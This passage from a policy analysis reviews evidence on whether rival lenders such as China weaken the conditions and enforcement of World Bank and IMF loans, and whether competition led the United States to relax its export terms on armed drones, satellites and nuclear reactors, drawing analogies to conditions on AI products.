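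McLean's data cover 807 World Bank policy loans between 2004 and 2017. Borrowers that voted more like China, or had more Chinese projects, accepted fewer prior actions overall. The pattern was clearest for some of the politically sensitive reforms. A country one standard deviation further from China in its voting accepted about 1.1 more conditions on public administration, compared with an average of 2.1 among loans that had any such conditions. The number of conditions on other subjects did not change with closeness to China.

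One weakness of the voting measure is that governments that vote with China may be the ones that most dislike transparency, and they would resist these conditions even if China had no money to lend. The number of Chinese projects is a better measure of an outside option, and its effects are smaller. Each additional project is associated with about one percent fewer conditions overall, a weakly significant result, and about three percent fewer on public administration. The effect on rule-of-law conditions is not significant. McLean counts projects rather than amounts because about 38 percent of the Chinese records do not give an amount, so a small grant counts the same as a railway.

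If the pattern holds, it supports the earlier suggestion that a ban on using AI to track dissidents could be among the first conditions that competing suppliers drop.

### Counting conditions or weighing them

All these studies measure strictness by counting conditions, but one hard condition can require more of a borrower than ten easy ones. In 2017 a World Bank loan to Serbia had a single condition, but it required the government to announce at least 20 public bids for companies it was privatising. A loan to Argentina in 2014 had more than 60 conditions, and many were as vague as making "progress in strengthening the regulatory framework".

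Winter and colleagues instead measured how strict the wording was in 3,641 loan agreements from 1995 to 2021. They chose some words that signal strict conditions and others, such as "facilitate", that signal lenient ones. A computer model then scored the remaining words by how similar their contexts were to those of the chosen words, and the researchers combined the scores for each loan. The number of conditions in a loan had no systematic relationship with how strict its wording was. Closeness to the United States, which predicts fewer conditions, did not predict softer wording.

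Among policy loans, governments that relied more on Chinese finance got conditions with softer wording, but Winter and colleagues describe their overall evidence on alternative sources of finance as inconsistent. They also found that wording became slightly stricter after the Bank lowered its target number of conditions in 2012, so part of the drop in number may reflect a change in how conditions were written rather than a relaxation of them. Their method detects whether a condition is specific enough to verify, but a specific condition can still be easy to meet.

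One of their findings shows that a lender can loosen its terms even without a rival. Loans the Bank approved in the last three months of its financial year, which ends in June, had softer wording than the rest. Staff who have to use up a budget want the loan to go through, much as a sales team wants to close deals at the end of a quarter. A supplier's eagerness to sell can therefore be mistaken for the effect of competition.

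### Governments that avoid the IMF and governments that cannot

The IMF lends to governments that are running short of foreign currency, usually in return for politically painful reforms. A Chinese loan can make an IMF programme unnecessary. *Bailouts From Beijing* (Sundquist 2021) studied 104 countries from 2000 to 2017. A country in trouble may seek money from both lenders at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of Chinese loans, so the study used changes in China's lending to all other countries. When Beijing lends more everywhere for its own reasons, a given country also tends to receive more, and that part of the increase does not come from the country's own difficulties.

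A Chinese loan worth one percent of a country's output lowered the chance of a new IMF programme by four to ten percentage points, depending on the controls. Since only about ten percent of country-years included a new programme, the upper figure would mean that such a loan almost always kept a typical country from starting one. But the estimates are imprecise. With the most controls, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one to 20 points, and with the fewest it includes zero. The method also cannot fully remove the effects of worldwide changes that coincided with Chinese lending. Sundquist controls for American interest rates and each country's growth and current account, but high commodity prices, for instance, could have encouraged Chinese loans while making IMF programmes less necessary.

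The effect should be stronger for countries that can offer China something other than cash. Sundquist's *How Chinese Loans Can Serve as Financial Bailouts* estimated it at 12 points for large exporters of natural resources and four for other countries, although the working paper's estimates of this gap are not statistically significant. Individual cases are better evidence for the difference. Angola had oil to offer and obtained its loan, but Western commercial banks were also willing to lend against the oil. Zimbabwe had friendly relations with Beijing but few exports to pledge, and China refused its requests for a bailout in 2014, 2015 and 2020. Sri Lanka also had few resources, but it was strategically important and received help. A rival supplier that is generous in general may therefore still refuse a particular buyer.

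Borrowers who do go to the IMF appear to face stricter terms if they owe more to China. *The Political Economy of Chinese Debt and IMF Conditionality* (Kern and Reinsberg, 2021) uses data on up to 162 countries between 2000 and 2018. It finds 2.58 more binding conditions in an IMF programme for each standard deviation increase in Chinese debt. The paper reports a 95 percent interval of 1.33 to 3.84, but the standard errors in its table imply a much wider one, from roughly 0.1 to 5, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

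This result is consistent with the idea that a rival lender gives a borrower leverage. Kern and Reinsberg argue that countries in trouble with Chinese loans first seek relief from China and turn to the IMF only when that is not enough. In their data, a default on Chinese debt made an IMF programme more likely only when the country had also suffered a severe shock, such as a recession or a natural disaster. By then China has shown that it will not cover the shortfall, and the borrower no longer has a good alternative to the IMF.

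A change in which countries borrow from the IMF could produce the same pattern on its own. Suppose five countries in mild trouble would each get 10 IMF conditions and five in deep trouble would each get 30, for an average of 20. If China rescues the first five, the average rises to 30 even though the IMF has treated no country differently. The IMF's conditions would appear stricter, although half the countries no longer face them.

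### Competing on the loan itself

A lender facing a rival can also keep its conditions and make the loan more attractive in other ways. Zeitz (2021), which McLean cites among studies of how established donors adjust to China, examined whether the World Bank imitates Chinese lending by financing more infrastructure. Such a shift would make the Bank's offer more valuable to a government that wants roads and power stations, so the Bank could keep more of its conditions without losing the borrower. An AI supplier could do the same by offering faster delivery or better technical support.

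Besides China, borrowers can now turn to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a multilateral lender based in Beijing that opened in 2016, although it has safeguard rules of its own. Kern and Reinsberg cite Qian and colleagues (2021), who found evidence that the AIIB's presence weakens the World Bank's ability to demand reforms where the two compete. The World Bank would then be competing not just with China but with a lender that has many member governments, several of which are also influential at the World Bank.

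Together, the studies support a modest effect on loan conditions. Chinese money probably helped some African governments, and perhaps governments elsewhere that are close to Beijing, get World Bank loans with somewhat fewer binding conditions. It also probably kept some countries out of IMF programmes, which may be the larger effect because those countries avoided all of the IMF's conditions. There is little sign of a race to the bottom. China had few policy conditions to drop, and World Bank policy loans still carried about eight prior actions each at the end of the period McLean studied, after more than a decade of large-scale Chinese lending.

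## Are conditions still enforced when the borrower has another lender?

A lender can keep a condition in a loan agreement without enforcing it. Researchers rarely observe both a breach and the lender's response, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as whether democratic reform follows aid or whether lenders pay out after a borrower misses its targets.

When a borrower breaks a condition, the lender may stop paying, so that the borrower keeps its policy but loses the money, or it may keep paying, so that the condition has no force. The difference matters for AI because a customer that loses its account for breaking a use restriction on a hosted model can no longer misuse that model, though it may go on to misuse a rival's. If the supplier leaves the account open, the customer can carry on as before.

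### What changed when the Soviet Union collapsed

During the Cold War, Western governments gave aid to African rulers whom the Soviet Union might otherwise have supported. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, argues that rulers therefore found it hard to believe that donors would cut off aid to a ruler who didn't hold elections. A donor that did so risked losing the ruler to Moscow, which it considered worse than having an undemocratic ally. Rulers understood this, so they could take the money without reforming. The threat became believable when the Soviet Union collapsed.

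Dunning tested the argument by reanalysing data on sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997. Aid had a small positive effect on democracy over the whole period, but Dunning found that all of it came from the years after the Cold War.

The timing fits, but donors also changed the kind of aid they gave at around the same time. They moved towards technical assistance, such as advisers and training, which is hard for a ruler to hand out to supporters. Gibson and colleagues (2015), whose work McLean reviews, argue that this shift pushed African autocrats to grant their opponents more political rights. If so, aid could have promoted democracy without any threat to withdraw it. McLean adds that recipients still had many donors to choose from after the Cold War. They had lost the main authoritarian one, so the loss probably mattered most for conditions that threatened a ruler's hold on power.

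Bermeo's *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015) attributes the same change to what donors wanted. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, received hundreds of millions of dollars a year for supporting the fight against communists in Angola's civil war. In Bermeo's model, a donor buys such a favour with aid, but dislikes that the aid helps the dictator resist democracy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the favour is worth 10 to the donor, the aid costs 6 and the damage to democracy counts as a loss of 3. The donor gains 1, so it gives the aid. If the end of the Cold War reduces the value of the favour to 8, the donor would lose 1, so it stops giving aid or switches to aid that the dictator cannot use for his own purposes.

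The dictator in this model never has a second donor to turn to. Rivalry still matters, since the favours were valuable largely because of the Soviet Union. But while Dunning attributes the leverage of a ruler like Mobutu to his ability to change sides, Bermeo attributes it to his usefulness in Angola, which would have given him leverage even if Moscow had refused to take him.

Bermeo tested the model on 129 developing countries between 1973 and 2010, looking for rises of at least three points in one year on a 21-point scale of democracy. These happened in between 4 and 5 percent of country-years. During the Cold War, countries that received more aid were less likely to see such a rise. Afterwards this pattern disappeared on average but persisted among the five countries that received the most American military aid in a given year. That exception supports the explanation based on usefulness,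 because donors apparently still gave those governments money that helped them resist change. But five countries a year is a small group, and heavy military aid often goes to places where democracy would struggle anyway.

### Chinese aid and broken agreements

If Dunning is right, the effect of Western aid on democracy should have weakened again once China offered African governments an alternative. Li (2017), one of the studies McLean cites on China and compliance, extended the design to the years after 2000 and found that the effect did diminish as China lent more. Li also used a synthetic control test, which builds a stand-in for a country from a weighted mix of other countries whose combined earlier record closely matches its own. Any gap that opens between the two after Chinese money arrives is the estimated effect of that money. The estimate is reliable only if the match is close and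 nothing else caused the two to diverge at the same time.

Bermeo found that in the years after 2001, when Chinese lending was growing fast, more aid from democratic donors went with a higher chance of democratic change. The coefficient of 0.399 means that a country with about 2.7 times as much aid per person had almost 50 percent higher odds of such a change, which would raise a yearly chance of 4.3 percent to about 6.3 percent. This result makes it unlikely that China has weakened Western leverage everywhere. Li's finding can still be true, because Bermeo looked at developing countries worldwide and did not separate those with a lot of Chinese money from those with little.

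The effect of Chinese loans may also depend on the borrower's political system. A 2022 working paper by Caskey, summarised in Stanford SCCEI's *Political Effects of China's International Lending on Recipient Countries*, found that the loans make democracies more democratic and autocracies more autocratic. The effect is larger in autocracies, where few institutions can check what the government does with a secret loan.

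Watkins (2022) measured compliance more directly, using the World Bank's ratings of projects in 42 sub-Saharan African countries from 2000 to 2014. Governments that received more Chinese finance were less likely to comply with their project agreements. Cottiero (2024), in *Understanding And Interrupting Authoritarian Collaboration*, cites this finding alongside a study by Brazys and Vadlamannati, which found that recipients of Chinese aid were also less likely to carry out market reforms.

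A government already in a dispute with the World Bank may look for Chinese money, so poor compliance could be a cause of Chinese aid rather than a result. Watkins deals with this much as Sundquist did for IMF programmes, by using an instrumental variable, which is a source of changes in Chinese aid that does not depend on the borrower. *Aid, China, and Growth* uses a closely related instrument based on steel. When Chinese mills produce more steel, China supplies more aid, whatever is happening in any one recipient country. The method assumes that countries which often receive Chinese aid get most of the increase.

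Suppose one country has received Chinese aid in nine years out of ten and another in only two. If the first country's compliance falls relative to the second's after Chinese steel production rises, the extra Chinese aid is a likely reason, since neither government influences that production. Watkins's instrument also relies on each country's probability of receiving Chinese aid. Commodity prices could distort a steel-based estimate, as they could Sundquist's, because a steel boom also raises the price of iron ore.

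If Chinese aid does reduce compliance, the reason may be overstretched staff rather than bargaining. A small ministry that has to run a Chinese railway project and a World Bank road project with the same engineers may do both badly. The ratings could also understate any drop in compliance if the Bank's evaluators are more lenient with borrowers that the Bank fears losing.

Watkins suggests two ways bargaining could produce the result, which correspond to the two endings described earlier. A borrower with Chinese money depends less on Western donors, so it can break an agreement and live with the penalty. Western donors may also find it harder to commit to imposing a penalty at all, and project ratings cannot distinguish this from the first explanation.

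Donors enforced their condition on Niger, but Niger did not meet it. After a military coup in 2023, the European Union, the World Bank and the United States suspended assistance and made the return of constitutional government a key condition for resuming it. China's state oil company CNPC then provided a $400 million advance on future oil deliveries, according to African Arguments' *The Beijing of It All*, and the military government stayed in power.

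Corwin, in *Ph.D. thesis data preparation and analysis*, found that Western donors increased their support for governance projects after a country signed an agreement to join China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. During the Cold War, by contrast, they often stopped pressing a country on human rights when the Soviet Union became more active there. But funding a governance project is easier than punishing a government, so the finding does not show that donors are still willing to cut off aid.

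### Lenders that paid without a rival

Lenders were failing to enforce their conditions long before China became a large lender. Svensson (2003) found no link between a country's reforms and the share of its adjustment loan that the World Bank paid out.

Svensson traced the problem to the way aid agencies budget. Once an agency has set money aside for one country, it has little other use for the money, so its officials gain nothing by withholding it. Svensson proposed setting aside a sum for a group of countries and dividing it according to performance, so that money withheld from one country would go to another that had performed better. If two countries share 200 and only one of them reforms, the agency might pay 150 to the reformer and 50 to the other.

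The same reasoning applies to AI chips. A chip maker with more orders than chips loses little by enforcing a condition, because it can refuse a buyer and sell to the next one. A chip maker with unsold stock loses the whole sale if it refuses a buyer. Conditions should therefore be easier to enforce during a shortage, even if the number of rival suppliers stays the same.

Political friendship can also protect a borrower. Kilby (2009) found that the World Bank was more lenient in paying out adjustment loans to countries friendly to the United States, while payments to other countries depended more on their economic performance. In McLean's general account, a powerful member of the lending organisation intervenes for a government it values, and that government, expecting protection, has little reason to keep its promises.

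The 1990s are a useful test because the Soviet Union had collapsed and China was not yet lending on a large scale. Ivanova and colleagues (2001) found that borrowers completed 56 percent of IMF programmes between 1992 and 1998. Haggard (1985) found that they completed 14 of 30, or 47 percent, between 1974 and 1984. The two studies may not have defined completion in the same way, and an unfinished programme can mean that the IMF enforced its conditions by stopping payment. Still, if rival lenders were the main reason borrowers break their promises, completion should have risen by much more than nine points.

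The best evidence on rivalry would come from two kinds of borrower. If a donor is lenient towards a valuable borrower that has no other lender, the leniency must come from the donor's own priorities. If it is lenient towards a borrower that has Chinese money but little strategic value, that would point to competition. Kilby's and Bermeo's findings suggest that donors are lenient towards governments useful to Washington, but neither shows that those governments lacked other lenders. The evidence on the second kind of borrower is mainly Watkins's result, which covers how borrowers behaved but not how the Bank responded. The donor's own priorities therefore look like the better-supported explanation for weak enforcement. A rival lender probably weakens enforcement further, and makes it easier for a borrower to ignore any penalty the donor does impose.

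Donors' aims in setting conditions have also changed. In *The Evolution of Aid Conditionality*, Guillaumont, Boussichas and Dsouza (2023) reviewed twenty years of research and found that conditions once aimed at growth in the recipient country now more often serve interests that donors share with recipients, or the donor's own national interest. A donor has more reason to act when a breach harms the donor itself, which fits the earlier suggestion that governments will defend anti-diversion conditions more firmly than safeguards.

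### Uganda and the World Bank

In May 2023, President Yoweri Museveni of Uganda signed the Anti-Homosexuality Act, which allows the death penalty for some same-sex acts. The World Bank stopped new lending to the government that August, and Uganda then discussed a loan with China. In June 2025 the Bank resumed lending, although the law was still in force. On this account, the Bank appears to have dropped its condition because Uganda might borrow elsewhere.

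But the Bank had not made repeal a condition. It wrote that the law "fundamentally contradicts" its values, and that it would propose no new public financing until it had tested extra measures to protect sexual and gender minorities from exclusion in its projects (World Bank, 2023). It also promised more third-party monitoring and more ways for people to complain. A Bank representative later said that the freeze had never been about repeal, according to 76crimes, a news site that covers anti-gay laws. Activists had hoped that the freeze would force the government to drop the law.

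The Bank did get its measures. The consultation plan, World Bank (2024), covered all 19 of its existing projects, and Ugandan officials, civil society groups and the Bank discussed the proposals in Kampala in January 2024. The plan acknowledged that the opportunity to change the projects' design was "severely limited" because they were already under way. The Bank later assessed the measures in two initial projects, according to 76crimes (2025), and the first new project went to its board in April 2025. myGwork's *World Bank resumes lending to Uganda* reported that in June a spokesperson called the measures in all ongoing projects satisfactory. By then the board had approved three new projects, in education, social protection and support for refugees.

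The value of the measures is disputed. Richard Lusimbo, who leads the Uganda Key Population Consortium, called them a façade because they rely on the government, which he considers responsible for the discrimination. The Bank also judged the success of its own test, at a time when it had projects ready to finance. The measures have at least continued since the freeze ended. In June 2026 the Bank and Uganda's finance ministry were training project officers in non-discrimination, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). A better test of the measures would be whether the Bank stops funding a project that excludes people.

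China probably played a small part in the outcome. Its proposed loan of $150 million for digital infrastructure was about 3 percent of the World Bank's portfolio in Uganda, which was $4.7 billion after lending resumed. NDTV's *World Bank Lifts Lending Freeze Over Uganda Anti-LGBTQ Law* gave an estimate that the law was costing Uganda between $586 million and $2.4 billion a year, partly through frozen finance. Even at the lower figure, the Chinese loan would have covered only about three months of losses. African Arguments presents the episode as a sign that Western leverage is weakening, but also warns against overstating China's role.

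The Bank had its own reasons to resume lending. It exists to lend, and Uganda is a large client. The Observer's *World Bank to lend Shs 23 trillion to Uganda* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Bank announced plans to lend the country about $6 billion over ten years. The United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, had also changed government five months before lending resumed. Competition could still have affected the case earlier, if the Bank decided not to ask for repeal because it expected Uganda to refuse and borrow elsewhere. Nothing in the Bank's public statements suggests this, but a lender would be unlikely to announce such a reason.

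Repeal would also have been much harder for Museveni to accept than the nuisance of extra monitoring in 19 projects, because he would have had to publicly reverse a law he had signed. Uganda accepted the monitoring after nearly two years without new loans, which suggests that the Bank had leverage over a borrower that was talking to China. The Bank never tried to obtain repeal, so whether it had enough leverage to do so is unknown.

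Other governments still take the threat seriously. Ghana's parliament passed a bill in May 2026 that would imprison people for identifying as gay. The finance ministry warned that signing it could cost $3.8 billion in World Bank financing and endanger a $3 billion IMF programme, according to Africa Confidential's *Parliament's anti-LGBTQ law risks $3.8bn in World Bank financing* (2026). The warning came a year after the Bank resumed lending to Uganda.

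## Armed drones, satellites and nuclear reactors: sellers who refused and sellers who did not

Conditions on exports of sensitive technology face more commercial pressure than conditions on aid, because a lost sale costs the manufacturer revenue. The United States restricted its exports of armed drones, satellites and nuclear reactors while other countries sold similar products, and it eventually relaxed its terms in all three cases.

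### Armed drones

The main American limit on drone exports came from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement that the United States and six other countries set up in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It now has 35 members. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) explains that the regime's strictest category includes any drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members should apply "a strong presumption to deny" such exports and approve them only on "rare occasions". The MQ-9 Reaper, the best-known large American armed drone, falls into this category.

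Countries that received American drones had to agree not to use them for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people, and US law forbids them to pass the drones on without permission. If a buyer breaks these rules, the United States can stop supplying replacement parts and ammunition. China placed no such restrictions on the weapons it sold, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018).

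Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020), in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, counted 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had them. They found that 11 of the 18 bought from China, while the United States exported armed drones to just one country in those years. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the United States and Israel blocked sales to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which then bought from China instead.

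The Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) notes that Chinese drones dominated exports even though they are not the best on the market in speed or payload, while superior American models lagged behind. Many buyers did not need a better drone, because a government can watch a border or fight insurgents with a slower aircraft that carries fewer weapons.

Because the United States refused some of these buyers outright, the sales figures are good evidence that refusal sends buyers to a rival. They are weaker evidence about the effect of conditions, since they don't show whether Jordan or the UAE would have accepted American limits on use to get a Reaper. American rules also don't account for all 11 of China's customers, since some were poorer countries that would probably have bought a cheaper model anyway.

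The restrictions did affect who bought from whom. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), a study of the years 1994 to 2019, found that a country's political system and the threats it faced both influenced whether it acquired armed drones. China's arrival as a seller made them easier for non-democracies to get, which is the sorting of buyers described earlier. But the American rules also burdened friendly democracies. Horowitz and colleagues point out that even France at one point needed American permission to deploy armed Reapers.

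### How Washington reinterpreted the missile rule

From 2017 the United States asked the other members to relax the guidelines for some drones, and it revised the proposal several times in response to their concerns. In July 2020, still without an agreement, the Trump administration announced that it would treat selected large drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the less sensitive category, which removed the presumption of denial for them.

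Soon afterwards the State Department approved the sale of armed Reapers to the UAE for the first time, as The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021) reported. But permission to sell did not quickly lead to sales. In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service still listed only France, Italy, Germany and Britain, all members of the regime, as recipients of American drones in the strictest category.

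President Biden kept the 2020 policy. *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (Wilson and Swope, 2025) reports that his outgoing administration allowed more flexibility in case-by-case reviews in January 2025. That September the second Trump administration went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter jets. The Jerusalem Post reported that the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy the more than 100 MQ-9s it had requested that spring. Saudi Arabia evidently still wanted the American drone, even though it had been able to buy a Chinese one for years.

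At the start of 2026, the missile regime's guidelines still contained the presumption of denial, but the United States, its most important member, no longer applied it to most large drones. The American conditions on use and resale remained because they are based on the Arms Export Control Act, not the regime.

Competition was a stated reason for the change. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* quotes a US official saying the 2025 policy would make the country "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". Administrations of both parties moved in the same direction, so one president's enthusiasm for arms sales probably doesn't fully explain the change. Officials may also have come to see the rule as a poor fit for drones, and a government gives up a condition more easily when it no longer thinks the condition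 prevents much harm. The rule was written out of concern about missiles, and in 2014 and 2018 RAND, a research organisation, played down the risk that hostile countries would turn drones into cruise missiles.

Attempts to bind the other sellers failed. China is not a member of the regime. It agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, but according to press and expert reports it exports drones in the strictest category. In 2016 the Obama administration proposed international standards for drone exports. Fifty-three countries supported the idea, but China never joined the discussions, which produced nothing.

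The number of sellers has meanwhile grown. Africa received about two military drone transfers a year from 1995 to 2019 and nearly 13 a year from January 2020 to September 2023, many of them armed Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, according to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank. Customers can become sellers too, so a refusal can create future competitors as well as help existing ones. The same press and expert reports name the UAE as an exporter of large drones, although a UAE official told the Congressional Research Service in 2018 that the country neither made nor exported them. The University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* notes that Serbia and Pakistan have said they will use drones bought from China to start their own programmes.

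### Satellites without American parts

In 1999 the United States began to control commercial satellites as weapons, after American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches. It moved satellites to the US Munitions List, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR. The rules also applied to components, so a European manufacturer that used an American part needed American permission to export the finished satellite. Washington would not give that permission for China.

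European manufacturers could avoid American export controls by no longer using American parts. Thales Alenia Space, a Franco-Italian company, advertised "ITAR-free" satellites and sold them to Chinese operators, which could then launch them on Chinese rockets. This also hurt American companies that had never dealt with China, because a manufacturer that redesigns a satellite to avoid one country's law stops buying parts for it from every supplier in that country.

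Estimates of the damage vary by source. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, put the loss at $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009, and about 9,000 direct jobs a year, in Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. More than 70 percent of respondents to the association's survey of manufacturers reported losing sales because of export controls, according to SpaceNews. But the association was campaigning for looser rules, and a company that loses a contract on price may blame regulation instead. The controls also began shortly before the telecommunications crash, when commercial satellite orders fell across the industry.

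The Commerce Department surveyed the whole industry for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). Slides by Nelson, one of the analysts who prepared it, give the sales that companies reported:

| Space-related sales, $ billion | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Inside the United States | 48.1 | 53.0 | 51.4 | 56.1 |

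Foreign sales grew by 48 percent in three years under the strict controls, while domestic sales grew by 17 percent. The foreign share of sales rose from about 9 to 11 percent. So the controls did not stop American companies from expanding abroad, although we cannot tell from these figures how much faster foreign sales would have grown without the controls. The loss estimated by the association works out at about $2 billion a year, which would be small for an industry with total sales of more than $50 billion, but very large compared with its foreign sales.

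Export controls were not among the ten issues that the companies surveyed most often said threatened their long-term viability. Those ten included domestic and foreign competition, labour costs and cuts to government space programmes. Export controls were, however, a more common problem at larger companies. Since most of the industry's revenue comes from inside the United States, an average across all companies hides the effect on the few that compete for foreign satellite orders. The controls may also have caused some of the foreign competition that companies reported, because European rivals could promise buyers fewer licences and delays.

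The controls took 15 years to loosen. Congress had fixed the classification of satellites by law, so no administration could change it alone. In a defence law for 2010, Congress asked for a report on the risks of relaxing the controls, and it later restored the president's power to reclassify satellites. In May 2014 the government published rules that moved many commercial satellites from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient list, according to the Office of Space Commerce.

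Congress kept the ban on satellite exports to China, even though European companies had removed American parts from their satellites to sell to Chinese operators. The government relaxed the controls where they lost the most sales and protected the least, but it still chose to forgo sales to China.

### Reactors and the gold standard

American companies can sell reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, called a 123 agreement after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The law sets nine criteria for these agreements, including that international safeguards cover the buyer's nuclear material and that the buyer get American consent to enrich or transfer it.

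The United States often asks for more than the law requires. It has pressed buyers to adopt the Additional Protocol, which lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) look for undeclared nuclear work as well as check declared sites. Under what American officials call the "gold standard", a buyer also gives up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, because both can produce material for a bomb.

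The UAE accepted the gold standard in 2009, and later that year it ordered its reactors from South Korea rather than from an American company. The Korean design contained American technology, so the purchase still depended on American consent. The UAE also obtained a clause that lets it seek new terms if a neighbour gets a more permissive agreement. Of the 26 American agreements now in force, only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet the gold standard (Menton 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*). The Additional Protocol is much more common. More than 140 countries have one, including all of America's nuclear partners except Argentina and Brazil.

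Talks with Saudi Arabia also started in 2009, but they repeatedly stalled over enrichment, the Additional Protocol and the role of American industry, according to Just Security's *How Congress Should Judge a Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*. The Saudi government invited bids for its first two large reactors from Russia's Rosatom, China National Nuclear Corporation, France's EDF and South Korea's KEPCO. It also said for years that it could work with China or Russia instead of the United States (Al-Monitor, 2026). China and Russia dominate the world market for reactors, while American companies have to rebuild their experience of exporting them. The United States therefore lacked the quality advantage it has in AI chips, which could have made its conditions acceptable.

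### The Saudi agreement of 2026

The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year nuclear agreement in July 2026. It requires neither the Additional Protocol nor a promise to give up enrichment. It provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment, after which Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement if both sides consent in writing. A plant using American technology could enrich to at most 5 percent, the level for ordinary reactor fuel. That limit could rise to 20 percent after a further study, and reaching 20 percent takes most of the work needed to get to weapons grade. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal.

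A separate safeguards agreement replaces the Additional Protocol. It lets IAEA inspectors visit "covered sites" at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there. Covered sites are only those where the two countries work together, and the agreement does not appear to give inspectors access to a suspected secret facility elsewhere. It would therefore help detect diversion of American material but do much less to uncover a hidden weapons programme.

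In return, Saudi Arabia agreed to work with "qualified suppliers" for its reactors and fuel. Both governments must approve any supplier that isn't licensed or funded in the United States. The deal would give American companies a central role and largely shut out foreign competitors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Reuters' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reports that the deal calls for AP1000 reactors made by the American company Westinghouse, a project worth tens of billions of dollars. The exclusivity terms may be in two confidential letters.

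On 8 December 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up a resolution to block the US-Saudi nuclear agreement, which left it due to take effect on 14 December, according to Inquisitr's *Senate defeats Democratic bid to block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49* (2026). The sponsors promised to try again, or to add restrictions, once Democrats take control of Congress in January. Another obstacle is President Trump's demand, a day after the signing, that Saudi Arabia first recognise Israel by joining the Abraham Accords. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reported that the text contains no such condition but that White House officials still insist on it.

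### What competition explains about the Saudi deal

Senate supporters of the nuclear deal argued that Saudi Arabia would turn to China if the United States refused (Zengerle 2026, *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). The administration had made a similar case in a report to Congress, blaming past inaction for letting competitors put American industry at a disadvantage, according to the Associated Press.

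This argument is fairly convincing for the Additional Protocol. Other suppliers have not historically asked for the same assurances as the United States, so a Saudi government that disliked intrusive inspections could have avoided them by buying a reactor elsewhere. The argument is much less convincing for enrichment, which Washington appears to have offered when no rival had. Russia and China have shown little interest in selling enrichment technology and have not supplied it to Saudi Arabia, despite their nuclear cooperation with the kingdom. Rosatom prefers contracts that include fuel for a reactor's whole life, and it would lose that business if the customer made its own fuel. Both countries also belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose non-binding guidelines discourage sales of enrichment technology.

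Rival suppliers could still have mattered indirectly. If Saudi Arabia highly valued a route to enrichment, offering one would make an American reactor more attractive than a Russian or Chinese one. But the United States also wanted things from Saudi Arabia that had little to do with selling reactors. The Biden administration had included some form of enrichment in an earlier proposal that depended on Saudi recognition of Israel (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). The Trump administration wanted to keep China and Russia out, and its demand for exclusivity probably left less room for inspections and limits on enrichment.

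Exclusivity may itself add some safety. The new inspections apply only where the two countries cooperate, so they would reach most of the Saudi programme if American companies built most of it, but they might not apply to a plant Saudi Arabia later bought from someone else. That gap could matter in ten years. If the joint study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia will then be free to pursue it alone or with another foreign partner, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026).

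Giving up conditions also doesn't guarantee the sale. The Bush administration said its 2008 nuclear agreement with India would lead to American reactor exports, but no American company has sold India a reactor since. The concession could also spread to other buyers, since the UAE can now ask to reopen its own agreement.

### Lost sales and other reasons

| | Armed drones | Satellites | Saudi reactors |
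|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's product | Weaker, but good enough for many buyers | Comparable | Comparable reactors, but no known offer of enrichment |
| Burden of the American terms | Refusal for many countries | Licences and delays; refusal for China | No enrichment, wider inspections |
| Time until the main relaxation | About 9 years after Chinese sales took off | 15 years | 17 years after talks began |
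| Terms that remained | Limits on use and resale | Ban on sales to China | Nine legal criteria, inspections at shared sites |

Satellites are the clearest case of lost sales leading a supplier to relax its rules, though the size of the loss is uncertain. The industry campaigned on those losses, and the US government eased restrictions mainly for customers it had little reason to fear. With drones, the US government worried about losing influence to China as well as losing revenue. Saudi Arabia had not bought a power reactor from anyone after 17 years of talks, so no sale had been lost to a rival. Threatening to buy elsewhere helped the Saudi government bargain, but its long wait suggests that it either valued an American partner or was in no hurry.

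The United States loosened its terms towards those of its rivals, but there is little sign that the rivals then loosened theirs further, so none of the three cases was a race to the bottom. It also kept many of the conditions that apply after a sale. In drones and satellites, it mostly gave up its refusal to sell, or a licensing system so slow that customers treated it as a refusal. These cases therefore give more support to the claim that competition makes suppliers less likely to refuse a sale than to the claim that it removes conditions from the sales that go ahead. The main exception is the Saudi agreement, in which the United States weakened the conditions themselves.

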